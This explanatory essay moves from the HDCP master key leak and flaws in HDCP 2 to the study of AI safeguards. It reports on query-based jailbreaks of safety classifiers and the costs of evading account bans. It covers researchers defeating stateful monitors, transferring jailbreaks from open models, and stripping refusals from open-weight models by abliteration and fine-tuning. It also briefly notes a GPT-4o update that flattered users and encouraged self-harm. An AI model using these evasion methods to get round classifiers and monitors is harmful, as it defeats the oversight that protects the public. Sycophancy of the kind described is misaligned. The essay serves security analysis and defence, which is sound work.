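But large files become less of an obstacle as storage and internet connections improve, and programs like SlySoft's spare users from finding keys themselves. The studios may also have valued AACS for the control it gave over the platform, since anyone who wants to make a player needs a licence and keys from AACS LA. The EFF concluded that AACS was a powerful means of control but would not stop large-scale piracy.

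AACS LA has continued to replace key blocks, reaching version 78 by August 2022. Its 2012 specification describes a new type of key block with better tracing and what AACS LA claims is an effectively unlimited capacity to respond to attacks. Ultra HD Blu-ray discs use a successor, AACS 2. These changes don't affect the discs that people bought in 2006, which the processing key published by arnezami can still decrypt.

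## The HDCP master key: when revocation stops working

A disc player has to decrypt a film to play it, so somebody could record the decrypted picture from the cable to the screen. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) keeps the picture encrypted while it travels over the cable. It also lets the player check that the device at the other end is a licensed screen and not a recorder posing as one. Intel developed HDCP, and its subsidiary Digital Content Protection LLC licenses it and issues the keys.

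Like AACS LA, HDCP's licensing body can revoke a device whose keys have leaked. But in September 2010 someone published the master key used to calculate every device's keys, which made revocation useless.

### How a player and a screen agree on a key

Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2003) specifies the first version of HDCP. Each device has a 40-bit public number, with 20 ones and 20 zeros, and 40 private 56-bit values. When somebody connects a player to a screen, the two exchange public numbers. Each device then adds up its private values in the positions where the other's public number has a one. If both devices have genuine keys, they get the same total, which they use as a shared key. An eavesdropper who knows only the public numbers can't calculate it.

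The totals match because all the private values come from one secret matrix, a table of 40 rows and 40 columns. 38C3's *The master key* (2024), the abstract of a conference talk, explains the rule. A player's private values are the sum of the rows that its public number selects, and a screen's are the sum of the columns that its number selects. The same rule works on a matrix of three rows and three columns, with invented numbers:

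| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the player's public number is 110. The licensing body adds rows 1 and 2, which gives the private values (6, 8, 7). The screen's number is 011, so it gets the sum of columns 2 and 3, which is (6, 9, 3). The player uses the screen's number to select its own second and third private values and adds them, getting 8 + 7 = 15. The screen uses the player's number to select its own first and second values and gets 6 + 9 = 15. Both have added the same four entries of the matrix (5, 1, 3 and 6), grouped differently. In the real system, both devices add the same 400 entries and drop any part of the total that doesn't fit into 56 bits.

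The screen then sends back a short value calculated from the shared key, so the player can check whether the totals match. The player also checks that the screen's public number contains 20 ones and is not on the revocation list. The licensing body signs this list, and new discs can carry it to players without a network connection.

### Why forty devices give away the matrix

Suppose an attacker has taken the private values from three players in the small system:

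| Public number | Rows added | Private values |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 and 2 | (6, 8, 7) |
| 101 | 1 and 3 | (9, 6, 3) |
| 011 | 2 and 3 | (11, 4, 8) |

If he adds the first two sets and subtracts the third, rows 2 and 3 cancel, leaving (4, 10, 2), which is twice row 1. Row 1 is therefore (2, 5, 1). Subtracting it from the first two sets gives rows 2 and 3, and he has the whole matrix.

This works because the scheme is linear, so any sum or difference of public numbers corresponds to the same sum or difference of private values. An attacker can even forge a device without working out the matrix. For example, with four-digit numbers, 1100 + 0011 − 1010 = 0101, so anyone with the private values for the first three numbers can combine them in the same way to get working values for the fourth.

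The example also shows that some devices are useless to the attacker. If he already has the keys from the first three players, the keys from a fourth with the number 0101 give him no new information. Felten's example in CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*, a 2006 blog post, originally had this problem. It used four invented devices to work out the secrets of a fifth. Readers found that the four equations didn't have a unique solution because one followed from the other three, so Felten changed one device's numbers.

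In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that 40 suitable key pairs (public numbers with their private values) are enough to break the real system within seconds on a desktop computer. They estimated by simulation that a random collection of 40 devices would supply suitable key pairs 29.5 percent of the time, rising to 94 percent for 44 devices and 99.9 percent for 50. Devices reveal their public numbers to anyone who connects to them, so an attacker can check whether his collection is good enough before extracting the private values.

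The specification did not disclose how the licensing body generated the private values. Crosby and colleagues proved that this secrecy made no difference, because any method that lets all devices agree in this way must be equivalent to a matrix that an attacker can recover. A manufacturer could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or about $64 for 40, and one dishonest employee could have leaked enough of them to break HDCP for everyone.

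HDCP's designers had told Crosby and colleagues that the system had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic elements of a chip. This limit ruled out the standard methods of the time. The researchers thought a secure design would need up to 30,000 gates. They recommended abandoning HDCP while few devices used it, but manufacturers went on to build it into players and televisions.

### The leak and the people who claim it

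The matrix appeared on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, in September 2010. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* dates the first reports to 14 September and Intel's confirmation to 16 September. Intel had tested the matrix and found that device keys calculated from it worked, but did not know whether somebody had stolen the matrix or worked it out.

Fourteen years later, at the Chaos Computer Club's 38C3 congress in December 2024, segher and Wanda (2024) said in *The Master Key* that they and others had derived the master key from devices. segher belongs to fail0verflow, the group that had calculated Sony's signing key for the PlayStation 3. He found seven to nine key pairs in firmware updates that manufacturers had published. The group couldn't easily extract more from Mac laptops, but Wanda had found that a few older Nvidia graphics chips protected their stored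 HDCP keys badly. bushing, who had also worked on the PlayStation 3, bought about 45 cards with these chips from an online shop and later returned them for a refund.

This is the speakers' own account, but it fits the mathematics. Crosby and colleagues estimate that 45 random devices would be enough about 96 percent of the time, even without the keys from the firmware updates.

The speakers also explain why parts of the published matrix are random noise. HDCP's totals wrap round like the hours on a clock, so halving a number can give two answers. On a 12-hour clock, for example, both 2 and 8 double to 4. The device keys therefore fit many slightly different matrices, all of which produce working keys. segher filled in the undetermined parts at random so that nobody could use them to work out which devices the group had opened.

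### Why a revocation list fails

A player accepts any device with keys from the licensing body unless the device is on a revocation list. This is safe only while nobody else can make such keys. When hackers published WinDVD's keys, AACS LA could still stop that program from playing new discs, because its keys did not let anyone create a new player. With the HDCP matrix, anyone can pick a public number with 20 ones and calculate the matching private values. The new device is not on any list because it did not exist when the licensing body wrote the list.

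There are about 138 billion possible public numbers. If the licensing body blocks one that a forger has used, he can freely switch to another. He could also give every recorder he sells its own number, so that blocking one would not affect the rest. Blocking every number that the licensing body has never issued would take a list of several hundred gigabytes, at five bytes a number, and the list would have to be updated whenever the body issued numbers for new devices.

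The licensing body could instead sign each public number it issues and have players reject unsigned ones. Crosby and colleagues considered this in 2001 and found it would accomplish very little. A forger can copy the signed number of a real television, which the television sends to any device that requests it, and use the matrix to calculate the matching private values. Revoking that number would black out an honest customer's screen.

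Revocation is even less useful against an eavesdropper, because he doesn't need an identity of his own. He can record the public numbers that a licensed player and a licensed screen exchange, calculate their shared key from the matrix, and decrypt everything on the cable.

The licensing body also could not simply switch to a new matrix. HDCP requires both devices to have keys from the same matrix, so a television with keys from a new one could not show protected films from any player already sold. AACS LA, by contrast, can put a new key block on its next discs, and existing players will still be able to read it.

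### Intel's reply

Intel did not try to repair the first version. Its spokesman Tom Waldrop, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Intel Threatens to Sue HDCP Crack Users*, said that using the key would require building a computer chip, which was difficult and costly. According to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*, Intel did not believe that software alone could use the key. The company also threatened legal action. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans devices that bypass copy protection. Intel told reporters, according to TechSpot, that several hundred licensed companies would keep using HDCP.

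Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum soon undercut the claim about cost. In 2011 they demonstrated an attack using hardware that cost about $267, according to Audioholics' *HDCP Master Key Cracked with $267 Custom Board*. They used a general-purpose board with a programmable chip, so they did not have to manufacture a chip. The same year, Bunnie Studios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* presented another device that used the master key and had an open hardware design that anyone could copy.

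Intel had better reason to expect that the leak would change little. HDCP protects uncompressed video. Two hours of it at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 24 frames a second takes up about 1.1 terabytes, more than fits on 20 dual-layer Blu-ray discs. A pirate would have to compress the film again and lose some quality. It was easier to decrypt the disc, which programs like SlySoft's already did. The master key would have been more useful for recording broadcasts and other video that never came out on disc.

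The legal threat did not depend on keeping the master key secret, but it worked mainly against companies. An established television maker was unlikely to drop its licence and risk a lawsuit to save on fees. The threat could not stop a hobbyist at home, and Dark Reading expected unlicensed devices to be easier to sell in countries that enforce copyright less strictly. Felten wrote in CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* that HDCP was finished as a security system but would probably carry on as before, because its main function had been to shape the electronics market.

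### HDCP 2

Digital Content Protection LLC published the specification for the replacement, HDCP 2.0, almost two years before the leak, as *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System Interface Independent Adaptation* (2008). The licensing body's *How is HDCP implemented?* gives wireless connections and compressed video as reasons for the new version, but the new design also removed the linear weakness.

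HDCP 2 uses RSA encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Each screen has its own pair of keys and a certificate, signed by the licensing body, that contains its public key and a serial number. The player checks the signature and the revocation list, then encrypts a random secret with the screen's public key and sends it to the screen. An attacker who extracts the private key from one screen can impersonate that screen until the licensing body revokes it. Extracting the keys from 40 screens, or any larger number, does not help him forge a certificate, because no screen contains the signing key.

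Although the method of issuing keys was sound, other parts of the design were not. In *Reposted*, published on Cryptography Engineering in August 2012, the cryptographer Matthew Green examined version 2.1 and found a flaw in a shortcut for devices that have connected before. The screen is supposed to store the secret so that the devices can skip the slow RSA step when they reconnect. Some screens have no secure storage, so they encrypt the secret and send it to the player to store.

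The screen encrypts the secret by combining it with a mask, a string of digits that flips some digits of the secret and leaves others alone. Applying the same mask twice restores the original. If the secret is 1010 and the mask 0110, the encrypted secret is 1100, and masking 1100 again gives 1010. The mask depended on the screen's private key and on a number chosen by the player. Players don't have to prove who they are, so an attacker could do the following:

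1. He records a genuine connection, including the player's number and the encrypted secret.
2. He connects to the screen as a player and sends the same number, so the screen will use the same mask.
3. He submits the encrypted secret as though it were a new secret.
4. The screen masks it a second time and hands him the result, which is the original secret.

He could then decrypt the film he had recorded. Another researcher, Martin Kaiser, confirmed the flaw on a Samsung television and a Samsung phone.

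Green also found a way round HDCP 2's distance check, which requires a screen to answer within seven milliseconds to stop people relaying films over the internet. The check came in a simple version and one for slow devices. An attacker could tell the player that the screen was using one version, and tell the screen that the player was using the other. This let the attacker get the answer in advance, with no time limit.

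Green took his post down for three weeks so manufacturers could respond. The licensing body released version 2.2, in which the mask also depends on a number chosen by the screen. Green judged that this fixed the problem "at least in new devices". Televisions already sold would keep the flaw unless they could receive a firmware update.

### Older screens keep the old version alive

A screen with only HDCP 1 can't use HDCP 2, so players that must work with older screens support both. Intel's *F-Tile DisplayPort IP Design Example User Guide* (2025) describes a display design with both versions 1.3 and 2.3. The licensing body still offers HDCP 1 licences and device keys on its *Licensing* page, even though anyone with the master key can make device keys for free.

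This lets an attacker avoid HDCP 2. He connects a recorder that identifies itself as an old screen, using a forged HDCP 1 identity. The player can't distinguish it from a real old television, so he can record whatever the player is set to send to one.

| What the player sends over HDCP 1 | Honest owner of an old screen | Attacker with a forged identity |
|---|---|---|
| The film at full quality | Full quality | Full quality |
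| The film at reduced quality | Reduced quality | Reduced quality |
| Nothing | Has to buy a new screen | Has to break HDCP 2 or extract a licensed device's keys |

Streaming services can make this choice separately for each film. The *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, gives every HDCP version a standard name. A service can use these names to check through the browser whether the connection to the screen meets a minimum version before sending the video.

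A studio loses the fewest customers by refusing old screens when it introduces a new format. Most people need a new television to see a film in 4K, which has four times as many pixels as ordinary high definition, so the studio can require HDCP 2.2 for the 4K version. It can't do the same for high definition without cutting off people whose televisions still work, so high-definition versions still rely on the older version of HDCP, whose master key has been public since 2010.

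## Studying a copy offline and probing a server through queries

The people who say they worked out HDCP's master key took device keys from published firmware and from graphics cards they bought online. While they worked, the licensing body could not observe them, limit their attempts or change the cards. If the same secrets had been on a server, the group could only have sent it queries, which the operator could have counted.

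### What a copy gives an attacker

An attacker with a copy of the program can retry as often as he likes without being observed, and he can read the intermediate values it computes before reaching a decision. The copy also stays the same however long he works on it. An attacker who can only query a server sees just its outputs, and the operator can limit or record his queries and change the system before he has finished.

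Reading a model's internal values can save an attacker many trials. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) studied attacks on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. The attacker tries to make the classifier choose the wrong category by changing a picture so slightly that people hardly notice. Each picture in the tests had 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. With a copy of the classifier, one calculation shows the attacker how a small change to each number would affect the decision, and so which way to adjust it. If he can only query a server that returns a category, he has to alter the picture and ask again, and most small changes leave the category the same. Two query-only attacks in the study needed averages of about 14,700 and 325,000 queries per picture.

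In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) estimated that open-weight AI models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Davies also reported that the time needed to find a jailbreak (an input that gets past a model's safeguards) rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models, and he credited such gains to developers' engineering work.

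### Why secrecy protects a key better than a learned rule

In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern ciphers meet this standard. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, and a wrong guess does not reveal how close it was. An attacker who has read the full design can do little better than guess, which would take about five billion billion years on average at a trillion guesses a second. Kerckhoffs's principle does not help once the attacker has the key, so film studios could not rely on it for disc players.

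A classifier learns its rule from examples and has no separate key. The rule consists of all its weights, and an attacker who can read them can find a mistake by gradual improvement, because a slightly better attempt gets a slightly better score. There are also always mistakes to find. Chen and colleagues' classifier labelled 92 percent of pictures correctly, so an attacker who knew nothing about the rule and would accept any error could expect one after about 13 ordinary pictures.

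A leaked rule is also harder to replace than a leaked key. A new random key is unrelated to the old one, but two classifiers built for the same task often make the same mistakes, even if they were trained on different examples.

An operator who keeps a classifier on a server relies partly on attackers not knowing how it works, a kind of secrecy that cryptographers distrust. This can still work if an attacker needs so many queries that the operator can stop him before he succeeds.

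### Queries, time and accounts

Suppose an attack needs Q queries and the attacker can send r queries a day. If the operator makes a change every T days that undoes the attacker's progress, the attack can succeed only if

Q / r < T

and the attacker can replace his accounts as fast as the operator closes them. With a copy, T has no limit and there are no accounts to close, so the Xbox One's hacker could take as many restarts as he needed.

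AI developers often add a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report getting past the classifiers guarding one of Anthropic's Claude models using only queries. The attack took about 660,000 queries, which cost $330, and used accounts that were exempt from banning.

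At one query a second, 660,000 queries take 7.6 days, so a relevant change every week would come just in time. At ten a second, they take about 18 hours, so a weekly change would usually come too late. A change is relevant only if it affects the mistake the attacker is working on. If the new version shares most of the old one's mistakes, he may be able to continue where he left off.

Ordinary accounts would make the attack more expensive. If the classifier flags half of the queries and the provider closes an account after 20 flags, each account lasts for 40 queries and the attacker needs 16,500 accounts. Both assumptions are invented, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

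| Share of queries flagged | Accounts needed if the provider closes them after 20 flags | Accounts needed if it closes them after 5 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16,500 | 66,000 |
| 5% | 1,650 | 6,600 |
| 1% | 330 | 1,320 |

Hearn gave a black-market price of about $100 per thousand Gmail accounts. At that price, 16,500 accounts would cost $1,650, five times as much as the queries. If each account needed a new phone number and payment card, at a hypothetical $10 per account, the total would be $165,000. Whether bans stop the attack therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open an account.

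A provider can't simply close accounts after a few flags. If the classifier wrongly flags one legitimate query in 1,000 (also an invented figure), a company that sends 20,000 queries a day will collect about 20 flags a day. The provider could look at the share of queries flagged instead, but the attacker can lower that share by adding harmless queries. To bring 330,000 flagged queries down to 1 percent of his traffic, he would have to send 33 million queries in total, which would cost $16,500 at the same price per query. A well-funded group could afford that, but it would take 50 times as long.

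The calculation covers only the person who develops the attack. If he shares a working input, others can each use it with a single query until the provider changes the classifier.

### Recognising an attack from its sequence of queries

A provider may be able to detect an attack even when no single query looks suspicious. Query-only attacks on image classifiers send many nearly identical pictures, so Chen and colleagues' defence stores each account's recent queries in compressed form and compares every new picture with the 50 most similar ones. If the new picture is too close to them on average, the operator closes the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag only 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures.

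The defence detected the two standard attacks 288 and 6,377 times on average before they succeeded. That is one detection every 51 queries, close to the maximum for a rule that needs 50 earlier pictures. The researchers then designed attacks that disguised each picture to evade the defence. The best of these still triggered 97 detections, so an attacker would need nearly 100 accounts to alter one picture successfully.

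An attacker could avoid detection on a single account by waiting until the operator deleted his old queries. If the operator kept queries for 100 hours, the attack would take over a year. If the operator instead kept the last 10,000 queries, he could push out the old ones by submitting random pictures, which would raise the cost of the attack from about $20 to about $1,500. Chen and colleagues state that the defence can't detect work on an offline copy.

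Later researchers assumed that attackers could open accounts cheaply, so they built defences that compare queries across all accounts. One of these, Blacklight, rejects queries that are too similar to earlier ones but doesn't ban anyone. It stopped every attack its designers tried, but Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers can use the rejections to learn which queries the defence considers too similar. By adapting to the rejections, the researchers raised the success rate of their best attacks from almost 0 to almost 100 percent, for $1 to $18 in queries.

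Chen and colleagues considered attackers who probe the defence itself. In their design, an attacker loses an account each time a probe is detected, and they expected an attack to require thousands of accounts. If a defence only rejects queries, the attacker can keep probing for little more than the price of each query. Banning accounts limits what he can learn, but only if accounts are expensive.

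Feng and colleagues also beat the account-banning defence with fewer than 25 accounts, and in one case with two. They needed fewer accounts mainly because their attacks used fewer queries, between 67 and 1,063 on average, at about 50 queries per account. Some of these attacks had easier goals than the 2019 attacks, such as causing any error instead of a chosen one, so the two sets of figures are not fully comparable.

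Defenders can respond by flagging queries that are less similar to one another, but this also flags more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed this trade-off mathematically and derived upper limits on the share of attacks that such defences can detect. A newer defence, described in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), also tracks how the classifier's scores change over a series of queries. The paper reports that it detected all attack sequences with a false-positive rate of 6 percent, while an earlier defence detected 97 percent with a false-positive rate of 42 percent.

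Even a 6 percent false alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If one sequence in 1,000 were an attack, the operator would get about 60 false alarms for each real one. That might be good enough to choose accounts for closer review, but not to close them automatically.

### Watching many accounts of a language model

An attacker can also split a harmful task into requests to a language model that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this with 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and well-guarded models usually refused. Asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent correctly. When a weak model split the questions up and combined GPT-5's replies, the rate rose to 50.6 percent, though some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. The attack used at most 12 queries to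 GPT-5 per question, so a limit on queries, or a ban after 20 flags, would hardly affect it.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one separately. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. It groups each new request with similar ones from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Most requests never reach this step, so about 99 percent of traffic has almost no extra delay.

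The researchers hid hacking tasks, split across accounts, in simulated traffic. The table compares their monitor with one that reads each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.5% |
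| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The improvement is modest, and the researchers say it shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large. A popular service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. It also could not accept the 1.5 percent error rate, which at a million conversations a day would mean 15,000 refusals.

The monitor looks more useful against people developing a jailbreak. For two months, six testers who knew exactly how it worked sent more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user identities. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak under new identities, and the monitor flagged these more often as related attempts accumulated. An attacker who spread 660,000 similar queries over 16,500 accounts would probably produce a similar pattern. The testers could delay detection by changing file names and vocabulary, which led the researchers to revise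 the design. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide some of their work.

To compare accounts, a provider also has to keep customers' conversations for some time. A provider that promises to delete them at once, as a hospital or law firm might want, is less able to recognise these patterns.

### Practising on a similar open model

All these defences depend on the attacker sending his trials to the server. He can avoid this by developing a jailbreak offline on an open-weight model and then trying only the finished version on the provider's model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines transferability as whether a jailbreak made for one model can work on another, even if the two differ in design or training data. If a jailbreak transfers, Q falls from hundreds of thousands to a handful, and the provider has almost no sequence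 of queries to examine.

Recent tests have produced widely different estimates of how often this works. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI model that carries out tasks for a user. The attack used strings of text that a program had tuned on a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The strings worked about 25 to 36 percent of the time on related Qwen models, but less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7 percent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

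Other methods transfer much better. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), jailbreaks that had worked on another small Qwen model succeeded 64 percent of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The older string-tuning method succeeded only 2 to 3 percent of the time on the same two models. A low transfer rate may therefore be due more to the attack than to the served model.

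An attack's success also depends on the served model. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) found that its best attack worked 46.67 percent of the time on GPT-4.1 but 18.67 percent on the newer GPT-5, where all the earlier attacks it tested failed completely. *JailBound* (2026) also practised on a Qwen model, and its attacks succeeded 56.5 percent of the time on a larger Qwen model. They transferred better to Google's models than to Anthropic's and OpenAI's, where transfer was weakest. Its results suggest that the prompts tuned most aggressively to the practice model may fit it too closely to work elsewhere.

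The new attacks' success rates come from the researchers who designed them, who used different sets of harmful requests, so the percentages can't be used to rank the attacks. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all date from 2025, and newer models may do better or worse. Transfer seems to work often enough to matter, though not reliably, and better attacks have made it more effective.

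A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can prepare many candidates offline. If each candidate has a 2 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 works is about 33 percent. At 18.67 percent per attempt, it is about 98 percent. Under the invented 20-flag rule, the attacker would then need one to three accounts on average, instead of 16,500. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, as with repeated attempts at writing an exploit, so the true chances are probably lower.

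The comparison with 16,500 accounts is also unfair because a provider's safety classifier is a separate obstacle. UK AISI notes that jailbreaks for the main model are much easier to develop than attacks on these classifiers. An attacker can use an open-weight model to practise against refusals like those of the served model, but he may have nothing similar to the classifier. In tests of the attack that reached 18.67 percent on GPT-5, the model often began a harmful answer, and a separate detection layer then blocked it.

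The attacker could try to build his own imitation of the classifier from the server's answers, but collecting them takes queries. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this attack on their image classifier. It used 8,192 queries per picture, succeeded 14 percent of the time and triggered 82 detections, fewer than any of the other attacks. A better version might therefore be hard to notice.

Providers can also use transfer. Before the main model answers a prompt, the provider can check whether the prompt jailbreaks small draft models, an approach the draft-model study explores. This should work best against jailbreaks that transfer easily, since those are most likely to work on the draft models too.

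A provider can also train its system on attacks made for other models. When Chen and colleagues did this with their image classifier, the success rate of one type of transferred attack fell from 59.1 to 16.4 percent. The retrained classifier misclassified 14.6 percent of unaltered pictures, so the attack added very little to its ordinary errors. However, the original classifier misclassified only 7.8 percent of unaltered pictures, so retraining nearly doubled the mistakes that honest users would see.

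## Open-weight models: safeguards that cannot be updated or recalled

Attackers can practise on an open-weight model before they try a served one, but if the open model can already do what they want, they don't need the served one. They can run their own copy, and the developer can't see their requests or change the answers.

After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI put the previous version back on its servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish corrected weights, but it couldn't replace the copies people already had.

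### What people do with a downloaded model

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can give copies to others, upload them to another site (a mirror), or keep them on an offline disk. They can also compress the weights to make the files smaller. GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (called Z.ai outside China), uses a base model with 700 billion weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. At two bytes each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Rounding each one to half a byte reduces this to 350 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

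Once an open-weight model is released, other people train it further and publish the result as a new model, which others then compress and alter. Casper and colleagues point out that these steps often happen in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible when a version does harm. They also cite evidence that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

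A licence can forbid such uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find offenders and sue them. CFG mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

A developer can do little to recall model weights once people are sharing them, as Meta found in 2023. That February, it offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for them. Within about two weeks, somebody had leaked the files on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people went on sharing them. Meta had never intended a public release, but a developer who regretted one would be in a worse position, because many more people would have the files from the start.

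### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring are separate programs that run alongside the model. The training changed the model's weights, so its effect remains in a downloaded copy.

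| Safeguard | Where it is | What somebody with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that checks requests and answers | In a separate program | Leave it out |
| Monitoring of users | On the host's servers | Run the model on other machines |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Edit or retrain the weights |
| Removal of dangerous material from the training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Train the model on that material, or give it the material to read |

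Developers can usefully publish a classifier with the weights. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) notes that such classifiers help prevent accidents and misuse by unskilled people, and save work for companies that build products on the model.

Refusal training is only slightly harder to remove than a safeguard that runs as a separate program. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, resisted jailbreak prompts. It added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well the model does on such a test.

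### Removing refusals

People commonly remove a model's refusals either by fine-tuning it on examples of answering harmful requests or by abliteration, which edits the weights directly. Abliteration grew out of a 2024 paper in which Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused, and that removing this part made models much more likely to answer.

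As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic then tried abliteration on it. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that this took about 2,200 hours of graphics-chip time and cost roughly $4,400. Afterwards the model refused about 3, 2 and 12 percent of the harmful requests in three standard tests. It did as well as the original on science questions and lost only a few percent on some measures of hacking ability.

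Anthropic sells a competing product and would benefit from restrictions on open-weight models, but others have reported similar results. A Hugging Face user who published an abliterated GLM-5.3 claims that it refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests, close to the average of Anthropic's three figures.

For hacking, an attacker may not need to alter the weights. In Anthropic's simulated tests, two simple tricks got the unaltered model to take part in harmful work 64 and 92 percent of the time, while neither worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Models probably refuse plainly harmful requests more readily than technical tasks that a security tester might also set.

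The $4,400 cost of removing the safeguard matters less than it might seem because, as with copying films, only one person has to do the work. If that person publishes the result and 10,000 people download it, the cost is 44 cents per download. A safeguard ten times as expensive to remove would raise that to $4.40.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of how well safeguards survive tampering. The team, led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights in nine ways each. Six attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful material, and two fine-tuned it on harmless data, as an ordinary company might. The ninth interfered with the model's internal numerical values while it was running.

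The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, or 7,560 in all. They scored each altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They then picked the highest-scoring setting among those that lowered the model's result on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack can look successful even though it has badly damaged the model's general abilities. The setting that scored highest for harmful answers on Qwen3-8B cut the model's result on the general test from 59 to 18 percent.

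Even with the limit, the researchers found an attack that raised each of the 21 models' scores above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less. A company that adapts a model for customer service may therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

Picking the best of 40 settings raises the scores a little, because some of those chosen will have scored well by chance. This can't explain the result, since the average across all the malicious attacks was also above 0.8 for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without added defences. Some models also had weak safeguards to begin with, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.64 before any attack.

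The score measures how convincing an answer is, and a small model can write convincing but wrong answers about chemistry. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers can remove refusals, but much weaker evidence that the resulting models are dangerous. Larger size doesn't seem to protect a model. In a smaller trial, a 32-billion-weight model scored 0.86 and a 70-billion-weight model scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

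### Attempts to make refusals last

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that its safeguards survive later tampering. Some simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and teach the model to resist it. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended in this or a similar way. The table compares two of them with the original.

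| Version | Result on the general test before any attack | Highest harmfulness after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL | 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | 18% | 0.76 |

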